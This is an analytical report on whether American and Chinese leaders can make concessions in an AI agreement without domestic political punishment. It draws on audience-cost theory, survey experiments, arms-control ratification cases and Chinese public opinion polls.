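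### Nationalist protest in China

Anti-foreign protests are another way for people in China to make concessions riskier for their leaders. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that foreign governments can judge China's resolve by whether its leaders allow these protests. Protests are risky for an authoritarian government, and so is repressing them once they have begun. If leaders let students march on the American embassy, they risk the crowd turning against them for being weak. Conceding then becomes more dangerous for them, which gives the United States reason to believe that China will stand firm.

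Stopping the protests instead leaves the government free to compromise, though it angers nationalists. Weiss's *Powerful Patriots* (2014), as ChinaFile summarises it, treats this repression as a credible sign of reassurance, because the government spends political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad.

Weiss's article compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the Chinese authorities let large crowds protest outside American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and the authorities prevented street protests. For her book, Weiss conducted more than 170 interviews and studied dozens of protests between 1985 and 2012, including ones that the government prevented, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations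 (2014). The prevented protests matter because a list of only those that took place would mostly show when Beijing was willing to tolerate them.

Weiss rejects the view that the Communist Party simply turns nationalism on and off (interview in The Diplomat, *Jessica Chen Weiss*, 2014). If it did, protests would show Washington only what the Party wanted it to see. Protests work as a signal only if the government is not in full control of them, because a crowd it could send home at any moment would not make a concession any harder. American officials must also believe that the danger is real.

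Snyder and Borghard object more narrowly that Weiss stretches the term "audience costs" by applying it to a government that lets hawkish citizens speak out. Protesters may be angry about the concession itself, whether or not their leaders made a threat. Her account is therefore easier to apply to a negotiated agreement than Fearon's, because a concession can cause trouble even if nobody breaks a promise.

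A limit on computing power seems less likely to provoke street protests than a bombed embassy. American inspectors at a Chinese military laboratory might provoke them, particularly if people compared the inspectors with earlier foreign intrusions. If Weiss's account holds for AI, we would expect Beijing to restrict nationalist protest, and probably online anger too, before making a noticeable concession, and to tolerate more of both when it wants to convince Washington that it can't concede.

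### Why a hawk may concede more cheaply

The same agreement may be easier for a hawk to defend than for a dove. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) explains this with a formal model. Voters in the model know less than the leader about whether circumstances justify a policy, so they consider what the leader would have wanted anyway. When a dove makes peace, they can't tell whether the deal is good or the dove would have wanted one regardless. Because hawks usually oppose such deals, a hawk's support suggests that the deal is good. Nixon, for example, had built his career on anti-communism before he visited Beijing in 1972.

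Suppose there are 200 possible AI agreements with China. Half would benefit the United States and half would harm it, but voters can't tell which are which.

| President | Good agreements signed | Bad agreements signed | Chance that a signed agreement is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 90 | 60 | 90 ÷ 150 = 60 percent |
| Hawk | 45 | 5 | 45 ÷ 50 = 90 percent |

A voter who wants to be at least 75 percent sure that an agreement is good would accept it from the hawk and reject the identical text from the dove. The hawk has this advantage only because voters don't know which agreements are good. If they did, perhaps because they trusted the inspectors who checked the agreements, the president's reputation would make no difference.

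The hawk in the example also turns down 55 of the 100 good agreements, while the dove turns down only 10. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) argues that improving relations with any rival requires a leader who is willing to make peace and able to deliver it at home. Hawks are better able to deliver peace and doves are more willing to make it, so the hawk's reputation helps only if he wants an agreement.

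*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) also considers the other country and the next election. In its model, two states that distrust each other have two periods to learn whether cooperation is possible. After seeing the first period's outcome, voters in one state choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party. When trust is low but continued conflict is harmful, a moderate from the hawkish party is the leader most likely to begin cooperating. Dovish leaders are better at getting the other state to cooperate in the short run, but mutual cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk started it.

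A dove may have an advantage in bargaining. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014) argues that an adversary has reason to offer more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because voters might otherwise replace the dove with someone less willing to compromise. China might therefore give a dovish American president better terms on inspection than it would give a hawk. Even with better terms, the dove could have more trouble than a hawk persuading voters to trust the agreement.

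Much depends on whether voters see the president as a hawk on AI in particular. Trump could cite his tightening of chip controls to present later limits as a hard bargain, while a rival could cite his talk of selling older chips to describe the same limits as a further retreat.

### Why a lack of punishment proves little

Presidents choose which concessions to make, and they avoid the ones for which they expect punishment. Even if a researcher listed every concession that American presidents had made to China on AI and found that none had hurt them, the list would not show that such concessions are politically safe. Schultz explained this selection effect for audience costs in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). As Snyder and Borghard summarise him, the higher the costs are, the less likely anyone is to observe them.

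Suppose a president who cares only about his approval is considering five concessions. Each would earn him 5 points of approval, perhaps through trade benefits or credit for making the world safer. Each also carries a penalty, which he can predict correctly. The numbers are invented.

| Concession | Benefit | Penalty | Change in approval | Does he make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control | 5 | 0 | +5 | Yes |
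| Incident channel | 5 | 2 | +3 | Yes |
| Exchange of testing methods | 5 | 4 | +1 | Yes |
| Limit on computing power | 5 | 10 | −5 | No |
| Chinese inspectors in data centres | 5 | 20 | −15 | No |

The president makes three of the five concessions, and his approval rises after each. Even with exact measurements, a researcher would find an average penalty of only 2 points for these three, compared with 7.2 for all five. A president who gains b from a concession makes it only if the penalty is smaller than b, so larger penalties never appear in the record. If the penalty for admitting inspectors rose from 20 points to 40, he would still make the same three concessions.

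The list would also be the same if accepting inspectors carried no political penalty and the president had refused them only to protect military secrets. A record without punishments therefore can't show that concessions are politically damaging either. The American and Chinese record since 2024 is consistent with both explanations.

Snyder and Borghard accept that selection is a problem, but think audience cost theorists rely on it too much. If leaders never risked punishment, their threats would not be credible, and the theory would have nothing to explain. Leaders also misjudge, which lets researchers see what happens to them. A 2000 statistical test of this kind by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco suggested that audience costs did not increase the punishment of democratic leaders. Still, leaders who back down may be unusual in other ways. Some are so secure that they need not worry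 about punishment, and others expect to escape it because their threat was vague.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem with survey experiments, which randomly assign concessions to hypothetical leaders. They can also look for concessions that leaders considered and dropped, or made in secret. What they look for would depend on which of the rival accounts they are testing.

| Account | Who punishes | What should happen with an AI concession |
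|---|---|---|
| Audience costs (Fearon) | Voters | The same concession costs more if the leader had publicly ruled it out |
| Policy substance (Snyder and Borghard) | Voters who already oppose the policy | The cost depends on what voters thought of such a concession beforehand, and hardly at all on earlier promises |
| Elites in a democracy (Saunders) | Advisers, legislators and officers | The leader bargains with insiders first, and their opposition hurts even when polls favour the deal |
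| Elites in an autocracy (Weeks) | Powerful people who can coordinate against the leader | The leader concedes less when colleagues could remove him |
| Nationalist protest (Weiss) | Protesters who may turn on the government | Beijing restricts protest before it compromises and tolerates it when standing firm |
| The hawk's advantage (Cukierman and Tommasi, Schultz) | Voters who doubt the leader's motives | A hawk pays less than a dove for identical terms |

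## Survey experiments in democracies: do voters punish leaders who concede?

Presidents avoid the concessions they expect voters to punish, so their record shows little about how much support those concessions would have lost them. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a fictional president. They write two versions of a short story, one in which he makes a concession and one in which he does not, and assign each respondent one version at random. Then they ask everyone the same question, usually whether they approve of how the president is doing his job.

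Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in party, age and opinion of China. If 60 percent approve in one group and 48 percent in the other, the concession probably caused the 12-point gap. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager used this method to study how the fairness of a settlement affects a president's approval. They told Americans about a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic and independently varied three features of the story.

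With 300 people in each group, chance alone will often produce a difference of several points between two groups, and about one time in 20 the difference will be larger than 8 points. A researcher needs roughly 1,600 people per group to reliably detect a true difference of 5 points. This is why most experiments vary only a few details, and why small effects are less trustworthy than large ones.

### Backing down from a threat

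Most of this research builds on Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Tomz told Americans about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

In both versions, the invasion succeeds and the United States does not fight, so the 16-point difference measures only Fearon's a, the penalty for breaking a public threat, and not s, the penalty for the concession itself. Voters who would be angry about any limit on American computing power would be equally angry in both groups, so their anger would not show up in the difference.

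Tomz's 16 points may overstate the penalty for backing down from a threat, because some people dislike a president for threatening war in the first place. To separate the two penalties, *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) added a version in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. As an invented example that matches Tomz's total, suppose 60 percent approve when the president stays out, 52 percent when he threatens and fights, and 44 percent when he threatens and backs down. Making the threat then accounts for eight points (60 − 52), and failing to carry it out accounts for the other eight (52 − 44). Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the standard design may overstate how much people care about consistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are.

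A president can also reduce the penalty by explaining why he backed down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that respondents were more forgiving when the president said new information had changed his mind. AI may give presidents more occasions for this explanation than most subjects do, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

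Voters also seem to care who proposed a compromise. Brutger's *The Power of Compromise* (2021) found that Americans think better of a compromise their own government proposed than of one it accepted from the other side. If that holds for AI, the two governments have a problem, because only one of them can have proposed any given clause. They could divide the credit, with Washington announcing the clause on testing models and Beijing announcing the one on military command.

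An agreement with China would also contain Chinese concessions, which a president can advertise. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents received higher approval when the foreign state conceded than after any other crisis outcome. But a president who boasts that Xi gave way makes the concession more visible in China, which may hurt Xi at home.

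Trager and Vavreck also found that partisan cues strongly affect a president's incentives. Party leaders gain by acting as people expect of their party when they are in Congress, and by doing the opposite when they are president. The theory of the hawk's advantage predicts roughly this pattern.

### What a friendly gesture costs a hawk and a dove

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) used a series of survey experiments to test directly whether hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy, and concluded that they are. The experiments also measured the penalty for a concession that breaks no promise.

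One of these experiments is unusually close to the subject of AI talks because the enemy is China. Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 about a fictional President Richards in 2027. Different versions described Richards as a known hawk or a known dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. Half the respondents then read that Richards had removed troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half that he had left things as they were.

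Compared with leaving things alone, withdrawing raised disapproval by 12 percentage points for a hawk and 35 for a dove, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. If each of the four groups compared had about 300 people, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 11 points between the two increases, so the hawk's advantage is very unlikely to be luck.

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted and asked for their approval again. If China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both the hawk and the dove, but the dove much more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk's approval was higher than if he had done nothing, which was the only such gain in the experiment. The dove's approval was still lower than if he had done nothing.

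Two beliefs seem to explain the difference. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a hawk who made it as a moderate. The first belief is the mechanism in Cukierman and Tommasi's model.

The 35 points probably overstate how much support a president would lose over a reciprocal AI agreement. Richards withdrew troops and got nothing in return at the time, whereas a limit on computing power would bind China as well. The closest equivalent to the withdrawal in AI policy would be a one-sided move, such as lifting chip controls in the hope of better relations. Troops are also easier to picture than computing power, so respondents may have reacted to them more strongly.

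### The ratification premium

If voters punish a dove so much more than a hawk for the same gesture, it is hard to see why doves sign arms control treaties at all. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can get such treaties approved but have to offer more in return. They use a formal model and four case histories rather than a survey experiment, and the main audience in their account is the Senate. Their work is still the most useful companion to the experiments, because it deals with arms control itself and shows what a president can do about the penalty.

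Kreps and colleagues define the ratification premium as the extra measures a dovish president takes to overcome a lack of credibility, usually by increasing defence efforts in areas the treaty does not cover. They suggest that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China, but would have faced a higher premium.

In their model, each politician cares about two things: the resources left for the country to consume, and its share of some contested international good, such as influence over a region. If the country spends a share m of its resources on its armed forces and its rival spends r, a politician values the result at

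(1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + r)

where g measures how much he cares about the contested good. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

Suppose the United States spends 20 percent, its rival spends 10 percent, and a treaty would halve both. If the rival complies, the American share of the contested good stays at two-thirds, and everyone gains the 0.10 that the country no longer spends on weapons. If the rival cheats and keeps spending 10 percent, the American share falls to one-half, so a politician gains 0.10 but loses g ÷ 6. The values of g below are invented.

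| Politician | g | Change if the rival complies | Change if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Hawk | 1.6 | +0.10 | −0.17 |

The dove benefits from the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he already thought the country was spending too much on weapons. Senators therefore have much the same problem as the voters in Cukierman and Tommasi's model, and can learn from a hawk's signature but not from a dove's. In this example, the credibility problem affects any president with a g below 0.6.

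The senator with the deciding vote knows less about the rival than the president does. If the Senate always approved a dovish president's treaties, he could pass a bad one, so it must sometimes reject a good one. An endorser can solve this problem. This is a legislator who specialises in defence, has seen the same intelligence as the president and is willing to vouch for the treaty. In the model, the endorser knows whether the rival will comply. In practice, such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and may belong to the other party, so they want something in return for their support.

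Kreps and colleagues show why an endorsement can be convincing even when the president has paid for it. Suppose the hawk in the table is an opposition senator who values denying the president a victory at 0.15. If the rival will comply, the treaty itself is worth 0.10 to him, so a payment worth 0.05 wins his support. If the rival will cheat, the treaty leaves him 0.17 worse off, so he needs 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32. Other senators can see the size of the payment, so if he accepted 0.05, they can infer that he believes the treaty is safe. A dovish president who knew the rival would cheat would not offer 0.32, because the treaty would be worth only 0.03 to him.

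The payment usually takes the form of military spending, because a senator who endorsed a treaty in return for a new bridge would look corrupt and be less credible on national security. As a result, a dove's treaty may reduce a country's total military effort by much less than the headline figure. Voters hear more about the treaty than about the payment, so the president keeps his dovish reputation while spending more on weapons.

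Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. Each pair has one Republican and one Democratic president, and similar international conditions.

| Agreement | President | What he paid for support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Weapons his administration already wanted | Senate approved, 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence budget growth of about 4 percent instead of 3 | Carter withdrew it |
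| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | Senate approved without a dissenting vote |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | Senate approved, 71–26 |

Nixon did make concessions at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted a new submarine and a new bomber, and he agreed to both. But his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that these were things the administration had been "determined to do anyway." Nixon also won over Senator Henry Jackson, the leading hawk, by accepting an amendment that called for equal limits in the next agreement.

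Carter had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. He satisfied the Joint Chiefs on SALT II but still needed a hawkish senator to support it. Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the Republican leader, Howard Baker, opposed it. That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military affairs. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and no affordable increase in defence spending could persuade senators that the treaty was safe.

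Obama followed a similar path but succeeded. He needed at least nine Republican votes, and his officials had at least thirty exchanges with Senator Jon Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama promised $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons and later added more than $4 billion. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, but another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty with the same package. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said afterwards that Bush could have told legislators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal available.

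Four cases cannot isolate the effect of a president's reputation as an experiment can. Relations with Moscow were better in 1972 and 2002 than in late 1979 or 2010. SALT II covered more than SALT I, and New START contained a newly negotiated inspection system, while SORT relied on an existing one. Democrats and Republicans had also moved further apart by 2010. Kreps and colleagues accept that an outside observer cannot tell a senator's partisan wish to defeat the president from sincere hawkishness. The experiments vary only the president's reputation, but their respondents will never have to vote on a treaty. The hawk's advantage is more believable because evidence from two such different methods supports it.

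For AI, the argument implies that a dovish president could get a limit on computing power through Congress by spending more on whatever the limit left out, such as cyber defence or military drones. China might then decide that its own cuts were no longer safe. The model leaves out this danger because it treats the rival's concession as fixed. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra American spending in the cases examined. Computing power is a harder case than missiles because the same chips can serve many purposes, so money for one permitted use might quietly defeat the limit.

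The premium may also be higher for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups engage with nuclear arms control, whereas agreements in areas such as trade may require compensating many more people. AI resembles trade because large companies would gain or lose a great deal from any limit. Polarisation raises the premium further and gives Democratic presidents in particular a reason to bypass the Senate by signing executive agreements. The informal AI understandings of 2024 to 2026 also bypassed the Senate, but they contained little that would have needed ratification.

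It is less clear whether Trump counts as a hawk. When he was preparing to meet North Korea's leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation might help him at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical in a companion article.

### Experiments on AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people want from AI rules, including whether the rules should be national or international. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, of whom 2,012 were in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare two proposals that differ in several features at once. Each proposal was for rules that would

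- protect people's safety or promote innovation,
- come from governments or technology firms, and
- apply nationally or internationally.

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both. Because the proposals' features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each feature affected a proposal's chance of being chosen.

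Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety won roughly 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those aimed at innovation. This gap of about 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans also preferred safety, and their average support for regulating AI was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, even for AI in warfare. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their country's competitive position, as research on trade and the environment has also found.

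These results are mildly encouraging for a president who wants an agreement. Making a rule international did not noticeably reduce American support for it, and making it about safety helped. He would do better to present a limit as protection from dangerous AI than as a way to manage competition with China. But in the pooled sample, people who generally favour international cooperation preferred international rules, while those who don't were roughly indifferent. The near-zero average effect among Americans might also combine groups that feel strongly in opposite directions.

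The proposals did not specify which other countries would take part, what the United States would give up, or whether foreigners would inspect anything. A respondent who pictured an agreement with Britain and Japan could therefore choose the international version and still reject a deal with China. Respondents also compared one set of rules with another, so their choices do not show how they would judge a president who accepted either.

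Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with respondents who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the better-off group. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and well-off professionals are an imperfect stand-in for senators or generals. Still, the result fits the idea that a limit on AI could be more popular with the public than with the people around a president.

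The survey also suggests that people answer such questions casually. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time, so a proposal's position mattered almost as much as whether it promised safety. This does not bias the results, because each feature was equally likely to appear in either position. Only 56.5 percent of the Americans passed an attention check, but the overall findings were much the same among those who passed.

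None of the experiments described here asked Americans to judge a president who made an AI concession to China. A survey could easily test this. Respondents would read about a president who agrees to a declaration, an incident channel, a cap on computing power or Chinese inspectors in American data centres. China would do the same in half the versions and nothing in the other half, and the president would be either a hawk or a dove. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. With 1,600 people for each, the survey would need more than 25,000, but a conjoint design would need far fewer because each person judges several proposals. The results could show whether accepting inspectors really loses a president much more support than accepting an incident channel, and how much of that loss disappears when China accepts inspectors too.

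### From survey answers to votes

Researchers tell every participant in an experiment about the concession, but many people never hear about a real one. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START. A majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent nothing at all. If only the remaining 17 percent had noticed a concession as unpopular as the dove's withdrawal from the Arctic, a 35-point rise in disapproval among them would have raised disapproval nationwide by about 6 points. Even fewer people might notice a technical clause on AI testing.

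A hypothetical president also has no history. Respondents who read that Richards is a hawk have no reason to doubt it and no other reason to dislike him. With a real president, most people already have an opinion of him before he signs an agreement. Many of his supporters would defend a concession they would condemn from his opponent, so the average effect might be smaller than in the experiments.

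Opponents could make the penalty larger. As Mattes and Weeks describe their experiment, no rival calls the withdrawal a surrender and no retired general warns that it will cost lives. A real opposition could repeat such claims for months, so that more voters heard about the concession and heard the worst version of it. The president would respond, though, and might have hawkish endorsers of his own.

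Disapproval in a survey does not always become a vote. Someone who dislikes a limit on computing power may still vote for the president because of the economy. But a leader who makes a concession can also lose votes among people who agree with it. Using American election surveys, Friedman (2022) found that voters tended to favour more hawkish candidates even after he allowed for how closely each candidate's views matched their own. Hawkish candidates benefited because they seemed like stronger leaders, and seeming more decent or compassionate did not explain the advantage. A follow-up experiment confirmed that hawkish positions make a candidate look stronger.

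A voter might therefore support a limit on AI and still think less of the president who agreed to it. Even a hawk faces some risk of this, because the moderation that helped President Richards could look like weakness by election day, especially if his opponent had promised to give China nothing.

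## Chinese public opinion and the room to compromise

Chinese leaders often tell foreign governments that public anger at home leaves them little room to compromise. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing makes this argument even though it can do much to control opinion, and many foreign governments now monitor what Chinese people write about them online. Like an American president's claim to be constrained by the Senate, the argument helps only if the other side believes it.

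Scholars disagree about whether public opinion limits Chinese leaders' room to compromise. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* contrasts two views. In one, leaders want to be popular, so they choose policies the public already supports. In the other, the Party's propaganda department tells the media what line to take, and the public follows. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, combines elements of both. He argues that outbursts of online anger draw foreign attention to China's threats, while the government's visible control over the anger reassures foreigners that China will carry out a threat only if they defy it. His main case is the 2012 standoff over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. He thinks a wave of online nationalism helped China seize the reef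 without much resistance.

### How hawkish the public is

In 2019, Weiss brought together five surveys of ordinary citizens, internet users and elites. She looked at what people thought of China's foreign policy, whereas most earlier researchers had measured how strongly they identified with the country. She found more hawkish attitudes than dovish ones, and internet users and elites were more hawkish than ordinary citizens.

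Two years earlier, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston had argued that reports of rising Chinese nationalism were misleading and that young people were becoming less nationalistic, according to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*. He used the Beijing Area Study, a survey of Beijing residents that he and researchers at Peking University had worked on since 1998. The survey measures nationalism with three related questions (Green-Riley 2024).

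Weiss's and Johnston's findings are more compatible than they seem. Weiss found that younger Chinese may be more hawkish than their elders without being more nationalist in identity. Someone can want China to build more warships without being unusually proud of the country. Weiss's measure is more useful for predicting reactions to an AI agreement because it concerns policy. Johnston's data are better for judging change over time, but they come from a single city.

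People who are generally hawkish may still accept a particular compromise. Andrew Chubb and the Perth USAsia Centre surveyed 1,413 adults in five Chinese cities about the disputes in the East and South China Seas. Respondents favoured a peaceful resolution over conflict, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chinese Public Opinion on the East China and South China Seas*.

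In a more recent survey, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, the Carter Center and Emory University asked 2,506 Chinese adults whether China should back down on its claim to Scarborough Shoal in exchange for each of three Philippine concessions. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report the results in *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*.

| What the Philippines would do in return | Agree, percent | Disagree, percent |
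|---|---|---|
| Support Beijing's position on Taiwan, even if unification involved force | 38 | 45 |
| Reduce military cooperation with the United States and remove missiles that could hit Beijing | 43 | 39 |
| End its defence treaty with the United States and become non-aligned | 43 | 37 |

In a random sample of this size, chance alone could produce a lead of about 3.5 points, so the 4-point lead for the second exchange is slim. Still, about four in ten people would give up a territorial claim in the right exchange, even though Chinese opinion is usually thought to be least flexible on territory. The two more popular exchanges would weaken the American position in Asia. A limit on Chinese computing power might similarly be easier to accept if the United States loosened its chip controls in return.

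The reasons people are hawkish also matter. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation, which is related to disliking the United States but distinct from it. He found survey respondents less emotional than the Chinese internet suggests. If he is right, evidence that Washington was keeping its side of an agreement might win over some hawks even if they still disliked the United States.

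### Which justifications make a concession acceptable

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested what a Chinese leader could say or do to make a concession more acceptable. In a 2015 survey experiment, they presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They measured a baseline level of support for making concessions, then compared it with approval when the leader

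- promised to use economic sanctions instead of force,
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country,
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development,
- accepted mediation by the United Nations, or
- backed down in the face of American military threats.

Each of the first four raised approval above the baseline. Backing down to American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American attempts to force them to back down may constrain them further. Putnam expected this kind of backlash when pressure comes from an adversary.

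The experiment compares only ways of conceding, so the results don't show that a good justification removes the whole penalty for conceding. A leader who concedes with a good justification could still be less popular than one who stands firm.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China on how people respond to tough government talk in territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, which resembles Fearon's audience cost. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out.

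Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government linked restraint now to success later, and when it recalled past injustice by foreign powers. Recalling past injustice may persuade people that the government shares their anger, though it might have been expected to make them demand action. Beijing could therefore denounce American technology policy in public while preparing to compromise, and in that case American officials would be wrong to take the denunciation as a refusal.

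Explicit commitments are riskier than vague language. In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and commitments drew substantial disapproval because respondents worried about China's international reputation. If Xi publicly promised that China would never accept a limit on computing power, he would have less freedom to compromise than if he had used vaguer language.

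News coverage can also change attitudes towards the United States. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) tested this in its 2025 survey, *Chinese Outlook on International Security*. Before answering questions about the United States, some respondents read positive, neutral or negative news reports about trade with the country, while a control group read nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of the United States was 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones, compared with 41 in the control group.

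Positive reports also seem to have softened views on policy. Among people who read them, 49 percent completely supported retaliating against American tariffs, compared with 56 percent of the control group. If each group had about 500 people, that 7-point gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce. CISS asked its questions immediately after the reading, so the effect may have faded within days.

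Chinese state media could repeat a favourable account of an AI agreement for months. Xi would face no legal opposition that could dispute it, while an American president would have to compete with opposition politicians. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion and international conflict, nevertheless warns against exaggerating the state's influence. Citizens judge a conflict for themselves, and their support for the government is conditional. This can help a leader who wants to compromise, because support for hawkish policies may fall as people notice the drawbacks.

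China's behaviour in past crises also suggests that its leaders can retreat. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, China has repeatedly backed off when it met strong resistance, and none of its foreign policy crises since a clash with Vietnam in 1988 has escalated to warfare. This is consistent with Quek and Johnston's warning about American threats, because a threat can make a retreat less popular and still bring it about if the leader fears war more than public disapproval. Chubb, in *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?*, suggests that a "silent majority" tacitly supports the government when it resists calls for a dangerous confrontation. He cites research by Chris Cairns and Allen Carlson, who found that moderate voices quickly became prominent online at the height of the 2012 dispute with Japan.

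### What Chinese people say about AI and the United States

The CISS survey is one of the few surveys of Chinese public opinion on AI as a security problem. CISS collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September 2025, and controlled the sample by gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how threatening various challenges were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

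| Challenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 |

About three in ten respondents rated the threat from uncontrolled AI as high or very high. They were more worried about losing access to foreign technology. The survey had no question about limits on AI. This ordering suggests that fear of AI may not lead the Chinese public to demand them, but people can support a precaution against a threat they consider only moderate.

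In a 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, two of China's best, respondents strongly supported regulating AI but rated it less likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change or pandemics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*. Only about a quarter thought AI would be developed safely whether or not China and the United States cooperated. These students are not typical of the Chinese public, but some of them will probably work in the ministries and companies that would carry out an agreement.

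Chinese people are also more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 54 percent of respondents in China said they embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States (Semafor, *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'*, 2025). A limit that slowed down useful products might therefore disappoint more people in China than in the United States.

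Chinese respondents distrust the United States but see reasons to work with it. In the Carter Center and Emory survey, 73 percent agreed that the United States "poses a threat to China's national security", up from 61 percent in the summer of 2025. Yet 71 percent saw a common interest in global security and 68 percent in technological innovation (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, *Threat and Opportunity*, 2026). Accepting an American inspector would go much further than seeing a common interest in technology, which some respondents may have taken to mean joint research or buying Nvidia chips.

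The Chinese government's recent language about AI would encourage survey respondents to give answers that favor cooperation. After the May 2026 summit, for example, CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) opened by saying that the two countries "should work together" on developing and governing AI. A survey taken after months of such language might find more support for cooperation, but it would be hard to know how much of the increase came from people repeating what they had heard.

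### Whether respondents say what they think

Respondents in China may not trust a pollster's promise of anonymity. China Leadership Monitor describes a typical online survey, in which someone opens a link on a phone, answers political questions and never learns who the researchers are or whether the government can see the answers. Researchers who ran another survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center cautioned that self-censorship had probably influenced some of their results. Respondents named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends, a result that researcher Yawei Liu said "counters common sense in China", according to The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025).

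A list experiment can estimate how many people hide their views. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) used several in a 2018 online survey of 1,602 Chinese adults. In one, respondents saw a list and said how many of those listed they trusted, but not which ones. One group's list had neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group's list added the central government. If, for example, the first group trusted 2.1 on average and the second trusted 2.9, the difference of 0.8 would mean that about 80 percent trusted the central government.

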